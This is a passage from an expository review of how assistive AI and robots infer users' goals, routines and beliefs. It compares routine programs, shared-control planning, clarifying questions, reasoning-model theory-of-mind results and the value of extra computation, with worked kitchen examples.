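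The same network also predicts the player's next action. Both predictions go into a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and estimates how much closer each would bring the house to completion. During training, the assistant plays with a simulated builder and uses the search to choose its moves. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual plan and the builder's actions.

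A standard reinforcement-learning method without search or separate predictions largely failed. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version contributed only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant contributed 27% on houses it had not seen before, and the simulated builder needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

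The researchers then switched the search off and let the trained network choose its moves directly. The assistant's share of the house was 27.3%, no lower than with the search. This is strong evidence, at least in this game, for doing the computation during training instead of at each move. The search was still useful for training the network.

The simulated builder also had to behave like a real player. A builder trained only to finish the house efficiently, with some random variation, predicted real players' actions poorly, with an average log score of 12.2 per action, where lower is better. One trained to imitate 18 recorded games by five people scored 1.9, but it built more slowly than people do. The researchers settled on a combination of imitation and planning, which scored 2.0 and built at about a human pace. Any network trained on nearly rational simulated users may likewise learn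 to interpret behavior that differs from that of real people.

Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. It also dug out the foundation once the player had marked the outline, which requires almost no knowledge of what the finished house will look like.

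## The case for inferring less about the mind

Much everyday help requires no more knowledge of a person's plans than digging the Minecraft foundation did. Someone can hold a door for a person carrying a box without knowing where the box is going or what the person believes is in it. On this view, assistants often spend computation on theory of mind when the task doesn't require it. They could instead learn the user's routines, choose actions that help with several goals at once, or ask the user.

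### Routines written as programs

When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, a driver can predict the next few seconds without working out where the pedestrian is headed. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce ROTE, a method that describes a person's behavior as a short computer program. In the kitchen, one such program might be "if the kettle is empty, fill it; if the water is hot, take a filter paper; otherwise wait", which includes no goals or beliefs.

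ROTE predicts a person's next action in four steps:

1. A language model reads a record of what the person has done and writes 30 Python programs that could have produced it. Each program's prior is the probability that the language model gave to its text.
2. ROTE runs every program on each past situation. It multiplies the program's weight by 1 − ε if the program predicts what the person did, and by ε/(n − 1) if it doesn't, where n is the number of possible actions and ε allows for noise.
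3. It replaces programs that have predicted nothing correctly.
4. The programs vote on the next action in proportion to their weights.

This is Bayes' rule again, with programs as the hypotheses. If there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. A program that gets 18 of 20 actions right is therefore 45 times as probable as one that gets 17 right, if they had the same prior.

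The tests used a simulated household and a small grid world where characters patrol or carry blocks. The baselines included *AutoToM*, an inverse planning method, and a language model that predicted actions directly. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached with any of three small language models, next to the accuracy of random guessing.

| What the method predicted | ROTE | Language model alone | *AutoToM* | Random guessing |
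|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Characters controlled by people, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Simulated household agents, next type of action | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE clearly does best, but the table is poor evidence against inverse planning. *AutoToM* did about as well as random guessing on two of the three tests, and it scored zero on all three with two of the language models, so it probably wasn't producing usable predictions. The language models had 8 to 16 billion parameters, whereas *AutoToM*'s published results relied on GPT-4o. The comparison does suggest that small models make much better predictions by writing programs than by using *AutoToM*.

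The household result is also less useful to a robot than it looks, because ROTE predicted only which of 19 tools an agent would use next, such as "pick" or "place", and not which object the agent would use it on. One of the household programs that Jha and colleagues print predicts "explore" whenever exploring is possible. Such a program may often be right, but a robot couldn't use its predictions to decide which object to fetch.

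In the human study, ten people acted out ten routines in the grid world, and 25 others watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these observers, even though the observers had seen three extra examples of each character's behavior. It did better than people on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", and worse on goal-directed ones such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But the players had been told to follow routines, so the study can't show how much of people's ordinary behavior is routine.

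ROTE's main advantage is its speed when making many predictions. For a single prediction, it is slower than asking a language model, because it has to write its programs first. Each program can take up to 2,000 tokens. At two milliseconds per token, writing 30 programs of that length would take two minutes in sequence or four seconds in parallel. Once the programs are written, ROTE only has to run them, while *AutoToM* has to call its language model again for every further step. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE's total time grows orders of magnitude more slowly as the number of predicted steps increases. A household robot could write its programs overnight for use the next day.

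The programs also transferred to new grids without rewriting. They were less accurate there than in the original grids, but still more accurate than the other methods.

### Predicting the next action directly

A trained network can predict behavior without writing programs. In *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022) trained one on data from people searching a collapsed building in Minecraft. For each nearby victim or exit, the network receives a number showing how much closer the player has come to it in the last six moves. It also receives a table of which rooms the player has visited and which victims remain.

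In one example, a player had just rescued a badly injured victim worth 30 points and left two victims worth 10 points each. In the next room, the network gave a probability of about 0.9 that the player would next treat another badly injured victim. It rated the exit as the most likely destination, even though other victims were closer, and the player did leave. The network had learned the player's strategy from past choices, without a planner to work out why it made sense.

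Knowing a user's routines also lets a robot act before the user has done anything. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that goal inference usually starts from a prior that doesn't include habits, so it can't use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight. It also has to wait until one goal stands out, which may leave no time to help. Methods that learn the user's daily patterns can predict actions minutes or hours ahead, and the robot carries out the predicted action itself.

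The robot's help changes what the user does. If it always brings the coffee at eight, she may stop going to the cupboard and start making toast, which recordings of her earlier mornings wouldn't show. When Patel and Chernova tested earlier methods with a simulated user who adapted to the robot, performance fell sharply, and some methods created more work than they saved. The simulated user was a language model, but the result still gives reason to doubt that accuracy on fixed recordings is a good measure of helpfulness. Their own method, which both learns from past behavior and predicts the user's goals, did much better.

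### Helping before the goal is clear

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program adds movements of its own. Many such programs wait until they are confident of the person's goal and then help with that goal alone. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

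Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the current probability of goal g, x is the position of the arm, u is what the user is doing with the joystick, and a is the movement the robot might add. Q_g is the total remaining cost if the robot makes that movement and then acts as well as possible for goal g. (Q is a cost here, so lower is better, unlike in the softmax formula.)

The same calculation applies in the kitchen. Suppose the user has just filled the kettle, and the numbers below are the seconds the robot would need to bring the right ingredients, depending on its first move.

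| First move | Tea (0.61) | Coffee (0.31) | Soup (0.08) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the tea | 10 | 18 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Towards the coffee | 18 | 10 | 20 | 15.7 |
| Between the two | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12.3 |

Going between the two is best on average, although it isn't the fastest move for either tea or coffee. A robot that predicted the user's next action and copied it would have no reason to choose this move, because it isn't what she will do next.

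The formula is an approximation. The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot must plan without knowing part of the situation (here the user's goal), and solving it exactly is generally intractable. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will learn the goal right after its next move, so each Q_g is an ordinary planning problem with a known goal. In the arm experiments, these problems were simple enough to solve that the program could update its help 50 times a second.

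The same assumption explains why the program never acts in order to learn the goal. If the robot will learn the goal anyway, trying to learn it has no value, so asking a two-second question scores the same as standing still for two seconds. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable in shared control because the user is constantly moving the joystick, which reveals the goal without a question. A program that did seek information might steer the arm to wherever the user's next push would reveal the most, which would probably infuriate the user.

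The program still has to infer a probability for each goal, but it doesn't have to settle on one. It counts only the user's joystick movements as evidence, not where the arm ends up. Otherwise, each movement the program made towards the cup would raise its estimate of the probability that the user wanted the cup.

An assistant can take most of a task to identify the user's goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. One program didn't help until it was confident which bite the user wanted, which took an average of 29.4 seconds, and it helped for only 31% of the time. By then, users had done the hard part, which was turning the fork to point downwards. A second program, which used hindsight optimization, turned the fork from the start because every bite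 required it. People finished faster and succeeded more often with the second program, and they ranked it above the first.

Users don't always welcome the extra help. In the 2015 study, ten people picked up a canteen, a block or a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer the program that waited, though the preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding study, the program also kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place when the camera had located the food incorrectly.

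### Asking the user

A robot that doesn't know whether its user wants tea or coffee can ask her. That may be far quicker than inferring the answer from her movements, but it takes some of her time and attention. *PACT*, a 2026 paper on household robots, measures this trade-off by dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every other step would score 0.6, the same as one that is right 60% of the time and never asks. This simple measure treats every question as equally annoying and every mistake as equally bad.

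OpenAI's guidance for its models is more flexible. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes its warning that trivial questions waste the user's time and that wrong assumptions can lead to actions that are hard to reverse. The model should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tries to calculate when a question is worthwhile. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much better the assistant could then act. The value of asking is

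V(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

and the assistant asks only if this exceeds the value of acting now. In one test, the costs depended on how many words the user would have to read and write.

In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct the assistant afterwards, because their corrections would also reveal what they wanted. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and generally asked fewer questions when given more time to think. All the users were simulated, and they answered whatever they were asked.

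REVOIR saves the user's time by doing more inference. With five possible meanings and five candidate questions, it may have to simulate 25 answers before it responds. A simple rule such as "ask when two drinks are both likely" takes almost no computation, but an assistant following it will sometimes ask when the user would be happy with either drink.

How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else they are doing. *LHAW* (2026) told a Claude model that the user was waiting to answer questions, working but available, or too busy to disturb. Each question improved the result more when the user was described as busier, which suggests that the model saved its questions for more important gaps.

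Several agents may also compete for one person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to each task as separate burdens. An agent can also search old records for the answer, but repeated failures make another search less worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

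In their model, an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly.

Questions also affect how carefully people check the assistant's work. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people prepared answers to everyday problems such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three prepared answers broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

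| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more satisfied and more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The acceptance rate for right answers was 22 percentage points higher than for wrong ones without the questions and 24 points higher with them, so people weren't obviously worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If one answer in ten were faulty, the questions would lead people to accept about 13 more correct answers and one more faulty one per hundred answers. That would be worthwhile for people choosing earbuds, but perhaps not for people making decisions about medication.

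People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error concerned one of those parts, and 43% when it concerned another part. A user who has just told the assistant that she'll install the lock herself may assume that it has also checked the delivery date. None of the cost formulas above includes this effect.

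### False beliefs and changes of plan

The main objection to inferring less is that it fails when people most need help. Suppose someone moved the coffee while the user was out. ROTE would correctly predict that she is about to open the left-hand cupboard, as she routinely does. But the program doesn't represent her belief that the coffee is there, so it gives the robot no basis for telling her that the coffee has moved. Shared control can make such a mistake worse, because if she steers the arm towards the salt thinking it is sugar, the arm will help her reach the salt sooner.

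Jha and colleagues offer a partial defense of inferring less, based on some philosophers' view that a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways. On that view, a program that reproduces all of a person's dispositions already captures her beliefs. But the robot also has to identify which fact she has wrong, and it can't do that from a program that outputs "open the left-hand cupboard".

Changes of plan cause a different problem. Suppose a program for making coffee predicted all of the user's last ten actions, while a program for making soup predicted only six. With the numbers used earlier, the coffee program is now 45⁴, or about four million, times as probable as the soup program if they started out equally probable. If she then decides to make soup, she has to take four actions that only the soup program predicts before the two are equally probable again. Hindsight optimization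 also assumes a fixed goal when it calculates costs, although it can change its help as the probabilities shift.

This ability to adjust was enough to keep a robot out of people's way more often in an experiment by Javdani and colleagues. People tied ribbons around boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two couldn't work on the same box at once. One program predicted the person's next box, chose a different one and then stopped tracking the person. Another, hindsight optimization, replanned whenever the person's goal seemed to change. With hindsight optimization, people spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot, though the results for total task time were mixed.

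Defenders of low-compute methods can therefore reply that an assistant should use them by default and pass difficult cases to a slower one. People may do something similar. Collins, Wong and colleagues suggest in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* that we understand our partners through small, approximate theories with just enough detail for the situation. Jha and colleagues found that rigid programs did badly in the simulated household, and they themselves think that inverse planning may suit partly hidden surroundings better.

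The reply works better for changes of plan than for false beliefs. A user who abandons her plan to make coffee starts doing things that are unlikely under the routine, and the robot can run the full inference after a few such surprises. A user with a false belief may do what the routine predicts until she opens the empty cupboard. To catch the false belief before then, the robot has to keep track of what she has seen and notice that the coffee moved while she was out of the room. This takes little computation for a few objects, and the robot could run the full inference only on mornings when something has moved. It would still miss a false belief with another source, such as a flatmate who wrongly told her the milk was finished.

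## Whether more computation during the interaction improves the inference

Passing difficult cases to a slower method makes sense only if that method gives better answers. Supporters of sampling expect it to, because each extra hypothesis should bring the estimate closer to the exact posterior. Supporters of trained inference expect little gain once a network has learned the task, and they can point to the Minecraft assistant, which did just as well with its search switched off. In a chat assistant, more computation usually means the language model writes more reasoning before it answers, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

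### Reasoning models and nested beliefs

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that reason at length with four that answer more directly, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. Hi-ToM uses stories in which people move objects, leave rooms and sometimes lie. Its hardest questions are fourth-order, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks David thinks the cake is?" ToMATO's questions are about the speakers in a conversation, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state in short stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

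| Model | Reasons at length | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Yes | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

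Within each family, the reasoning models scored higher than the non-reasoning models on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, o3 and Qwen3-32B scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, while the other three reasoning models scored lower. The gap was widest on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-R1 got 20% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 61%.

The researchers then varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its Hi-ToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, while its scores on the other two sets barely changed. Cutting reasoning short helped Qwen3-8B, which scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM when made to answer after 1,500 tokens, well above its score with either free reasoning or none. Some reasoning was still useful, since a prompt to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score by about six points.

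Removing the answer options also raised the reasoning models' scores. Hi-ToM offers 15 options per question. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell by about five points. In the reasoning they read, Gong and colleagues saw models going through the options and trying to justify each one instead of working out what each character had seen.

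Part of the decline may come from how the researchers ran the test. They capped output at 2,048 tokens for models that supported a limit. At four or five characters per token, that is 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length range where DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster. Some of those responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. If so, stopping the model early would help simply because it forces an answer, and removing 15 options would help because the model has less to write about.

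An audit in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found faults in Hi-ToM. Each question appears twice, in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the two copies have different official answers. A model that answers both copies the same way can therefore score at most 77% on the fourth-order questions. For 85% of these questions, the right answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question about the same story, so shallow reasoning will often produce it. This may have helped the models that reasoned less.

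### Late-2026 models

You and colleagues wrote a new set of questions, HopToM, in which each level of belief depends on a different event in the story. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without answer options. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models. (The first row includes stories written as dialogue, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the step-by-step row.)

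| Method | Fourth-order questions | Fifth-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Written records and a solver | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| The same, with extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The decline that Gong and colleagues found does not appear here. Extended thinking roughly tripled accuracy on fourth-order questions, a far larger change than the difference in stories could plausibly explain. But the researchers only switched thinking on and did not test several levels of effort, so accuracy could still fall at the highest settings.

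The effect of answer options now depends on the model. When You and colleagues added seven options, Opus 5.5 rose from 34% to 92%, Gemini rose by ten points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed and DeepSeek fell by six points. These runs did not request extended thinking, so they don't directly repeat Gong's test. Opus 5.5 may have thought anyway, because *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) notes that users can't turn its thinking off. Either way, its 92% score with options is weak evidence of how well an assistant would do when its user never lists the possible beliefs.

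Other tests suggest that a small amount of thinking has most of the effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested whether models apply unstated constraints when they should. Turning thinking on made Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 apply a constraint even to questions from which the researchers had removed it. Raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no further difference.

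The benefit also varies with the mental state being inferred. In *PerSo* (2026), a test based on attempts at persuasion, thinking raised the 35-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5's accuracy on emotions from 36% to 41% but lowered its accuracy on intentions from 74% to 67%. Earlier, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models cope better with reworded versions of standard psychology tests. They attributed this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind.

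For a current chat assistant, some thinking is clearly worthwhile when a question involves several people who saw different things, but the case for thinking at length about a single user's wishes is much weaker.

### How thinking changes "some" and "or"

A user who says "some of the milk has gone bad" normally means that some of it is still good, though the sentence would be literally true even if all of it had gone bad. Linguists call this unstated "not all" an implicature, something a listener infers that the speaker didn't say. "Or" often implies "not both" in the same way, since someone who asks for tea or coffee seldom wants both.

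In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what speakers meant by sentences containing "some" or "or", and varied only how much the models thought. Thinking made 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Qwen3-32B chose the "not all" reading of "some" 51 percentage points less often with thinking than without, and GPT-5 chose it 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 showed the opposite effect, and the direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question format.

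The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at various points and asked for an answer to find out when its interpretation changed. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after it had finished reasoning. It had often reached the intended meaning early, then rejected it by checking what the sentence strictly entails.

Thinking did help with meanings that depend on context. For example, Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate at interpreting indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. An assistant that thinks longer may therefore correctly understand "I've already had two cups" as a refusal. But it may also throw out good milk because it interprets "some" as allowing for "all".

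Kou and colleagues tried taking the answer from the first 128 tokens whenever a question concerned what someone meant by "some" or "or". This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one group of these questions from 1.2% to 20.5%. Neither the literal nor the implied reading of these words is a logical error, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer can make a change in interpretation look like a loss of ability.

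### More text or more hypotheses

Sampling and written reasoning can both use more computation, but there is a mathematical reason to expect improvement only from sampling. If an assistant could draw N independent particles from the exact posterior, its estimate of a probability p would typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/N). For coffee, with p = 0.82, the error would be about 0.12 with ten particles and 0.012 with a thousand. The weighted particles of a real filter are less efficient, but they also approach the exact posterior as their number grows.

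A written chain of reasoning has no such guarantee. Each sentence depends on the ones before it, so the model may write a thousand more words elaborating the same mistaken guess. Nothing requires it to consider a rival explanation or to weight that explanation by how well it predicts the user's actions.

Reconsidering an answer can lower accuracy. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time. Each time it reconsiders, it abandons a right answer 10% of the time and corrects a wrong one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% after one round, and falls towards 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 67% with further rounds. If the model could check its work and abandoned right answers only 2% of the time, its accuracy would rise towards 91%. This may be why long reasoning helps more with mathematics, where a model can test each step, than with inferring someone's unspoken wishes.

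Models do abandon correct answers in practice. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) tested models on visual and mathematical problems and found that stopping at the first correct answer improved accuracy by up to 21%. Stopping there requires already knowing the answer, so the figure measures how much accuracy models lose by continuing, not how much a designer could recover. Ordinary methods for shortening the reasoning cut a lot of text but didn't prevent these losses.

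Language models can also use text to keep better track of the evidence. The written records in the HopToM table came from HopTrace, a method in which a model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A small program then looks up the answer to each question in those records. HopTrace used about 4,200 tokens per story, while two methods that questioned the model repeatedly used 86,000 and 165,000 and were less accurate. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered them all correctly.

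Considering more hypotheses won't help if the model of the user is wrong, as it was for the user with the filter paper in her tea strainer. Long reasoning can sometimes expose this kind of error, at least in science. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), where models ran simulated experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 identified a missing mechanism in 35% of cases at its default effort and 92% at very high effort. But Qwen3.8 wrote almost as much by default as Opus did at maximum effort, and found the truth in only 38% of cases where the assumed physics was wrong.

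### What another second of thinking is worth

To reason well about a user's mind, an assistant must first decide whether to do so and how deeply. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues argue that research on language models tends to test only the inference and not this decision.

The standard rule comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 proposed treating computation as an action with a benefit and a cost:

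value of computing = expected value of acting afterwards − value of acting now − cost of the delay

The assistant should compute only if this is positive. REVOIR makes the same comparison before asking a question, but here the assistant runs its own slower method instead of asking the user.

Suppose the user has filled the kettle, and the robot's fast estimate is 0.61 for tea, 0.31 for coffee and 0.08 for soup. Bringing the right ingredients saves her 20 seconds, and bringing the wrong ones costs her 10. If the robot goes for the tea now, it saves her 0.61 × 20 − 0.39 × 10 = 8.3 seconds on average. From past mornings, the robot expects a slower inference to end in one of two ways:

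| Result | Chance of this result | Tea | Coffee | Soup | Average saving from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to tea | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 17 seconds |
| Points to coffee | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 11 seconds |

The average saving after the slower inference is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 11 = 14.6 seconds, a gain of 6.3 seconds. If each second of delay takes up a second of the user's time, the inference is worth running if it takes four seconds but not if it takes ten.

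The slower inference helps only on mornings when it changes what the robot does. If the faster and slower inferences both point to tea, the slower one gives a better probability but no benefit. It also gives no benefit if the robot's next step is to fetch a cup, which the user needs for either drink.

The penalty for delay is rarely constant. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) models it as the change in the world while the agent deliberates. In the kitchen, the penalty rises sharply once the user heads for the cupboard.

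Difficult cases also tend to take longest, which makes averages misleading. In *Late but Valuable*, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept simulated laboratory samples. With no time limit, thinking cut the average loss from poor decisions by 79%. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, the answers produced with thinking that arrived too late would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time. Multiplying the average benefit of thinking by the share of answers that met the deadline gave about twice the actual benefit.

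### Switching between fast and slow inference

Calculating the value of every possible computation would itself take time, so practical systems use simpler signals. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) used surprise as the signal. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good-enough option. They recorded 687 journeys by people steering a figure through small mazes to an exit. Each person made some journeys with everything in view, some without knowing which exit was which, and some seeing only the nearest part of the maze.

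Their full model considered four goals, 24 beliefs about the arrangement of the exits and two about the walls, or 192 combinations. Three simpler models each fixed some of these beliefs in advance. The simplest assumed that the person knew everything the observer knew, which left only the four goals. The switching program worked as follows:

1. It started with the simplest model.
2. After each move, it added −ln P(move) to a running total, where P(move) is the probability the current model had given to that move.
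3. When the total passed 20, it tested all three simple models on the moves so far and switched to the one that explained them best.
4. It raised the threshold by half, to avoid switching constantly.

A move with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the total. But a move with a probability of 0.5 still adds 0.69, so 29 sensible choices between two equally good routes would trigger a review. Pöppel and Kopp therefore also tried ln(1 + P_max − P(move)), where P_max is the highest probability the model assigns to any move. This adds nothing when the person makes a move with that probability.

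The switching program took 2.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 33.2 for the full model. The switching program's average prediction error was also lower, at 34.2 compared with 43.7. The full model often considered so many combinations of goal and belief that almost any move looked equally likely. The time saving is more reliable than the accuracy gain, because the scoring method favored the switching program. After a switch, its score used the new model's predictions for the earlier moves as well, although it hadn't made those predictions at the time. Even with this advantage, it practically tied with the full model when people didn't know which exit was which.

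Gong and colleagues' slow-to-fast method works in the opposite direction. The model starts by reasoning at length while a program counts uses of the word "wait", which often marks a revision in the reasoning. At the third "wait", the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. On Hi-ToM, this raised one 32-billion-parameter model's score from 57.1% to 70.1%, but Qwen3-32B's score rose by only 0.2 points. The effects on the two easier sets were mostly small, and some were negative. Counting "wait" is a crude measure of unproductive reasoning, and the output limit may explain some of the gain here too.

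A second version, think-to-match, also hides the answer options until the model has finished reasoning. It helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two sets, whose questions are so open-ended that a model can reach a reasonable answer not among the options.

### When the fast estimate is confidently wrong

All of these rules are circular if the fast method also decides when to call the slow one. Suppose the exact posterior for coffee is 0.82 but a fast network estimates 0.97. With the savings used above, choosing correctly instead of wrongly is worth 30 seconds. Certainty about the user's goal is therefore worth at most 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 seconds under the exact posterior, but only 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 seconds under the network's estimate. An assistant relying on the network would skip a three-second check that might well be worthwhile, and it would skip more checks if the network were more overconfident.

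Many rules for stopping a language model's reasoning are weak because they rely on measurements of the same model whose judgment is in doubt. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) lists rules based on the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions and its internal signals. *AutoToM* also uses entropy to decide when to expand its model of a person.

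Surprise is a better trigger because it depends on what the user does, but a robot that relies on it will miss a false belief that leads her to do what the robot expects. For example, a cupboard might hold both coffee and tea until someone moves the coffee without the user knowing. If she then goes to that cupboard for coffee, a robot that assumes she knows about the move will infer that she wants tea.

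Systems that add new hypotheses when the old ones fit badly usually use a fixed threshold for how bad the fit must be. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) points out that a wider set of hypotheses brings benefits for the rest of the interaction. A robot should therefore be quicker to look for new explanations at the start of a three-hour dinner than when the user is putting away the last plate.

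A trigger based on the stakes can work even when the fast estimate is fairly overconfident. If a wrong guess would waste ten minutes of the user's time instead of ten seconds, the network's estimated 3% chance of error makes certainty worth up to 0.03 × 620 = 18.6 seconds, enough to justify the three-second check. But if the network gave its guess a probability of 0.9999, certainty would be worth only 0.06 seconds, too little to justify the check. For actions that are hard to undo, a designer would do better to require the slow check whatever the confidence. The rule should be set outside the language model, since the same paper cites evidence that the number of points at stake has only a weak effect on how reasoning models allocate their computation.

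Another option is to give the decision to a separate controller. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a controller chose what work an agent should do next, and its judgments of that work were more reliable than the agent's own confidence. The tests used general agent tasks, not inferences about people. *Same Context, Different Agents* gives a reason for outside control. Its GPT-5.5 agents often answered questions about data without looking at the data, and raising their reasoning effort hardly changed this, but they did look when an outside program prompted them for evidence. With GPT-5.4, however, turning on reasoning was enough to fix the problem.

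Designers can also run the slow method on randomly chosen cases. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to measure how the chance of a correct answer changes with more computation. A household robot that interprets a thousand actions a day could randomly recheck one in fifty overnight, when delay doesn't matter. If the fast network gave wrong answers with high confidence 3% of the time, and the slow method caught those errors, the rechecks would find about four a week. The designer could then lower the network's confidence in similar situations or use the slow method for them from the start. But if both methods rely on the same wrong likelihood for filter paper, rechecking won't reveal the mistake.

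## What each approximation loses in calibration

To measure calibration, a designer compares a method's probabilities with what users turned out to want. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

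Here n_b of the n predictions fall into bin b. Suppose a robot gives its best guess a probability of 90% on 60 mornings and is right on 48 of them, or 80%. On another 40 mornings it gives its best guess 60% and is right on 24, or 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Like the reliability curve, the ECE doesn't show whether the estimates are informative.

### Users who are less rational than the model assumes

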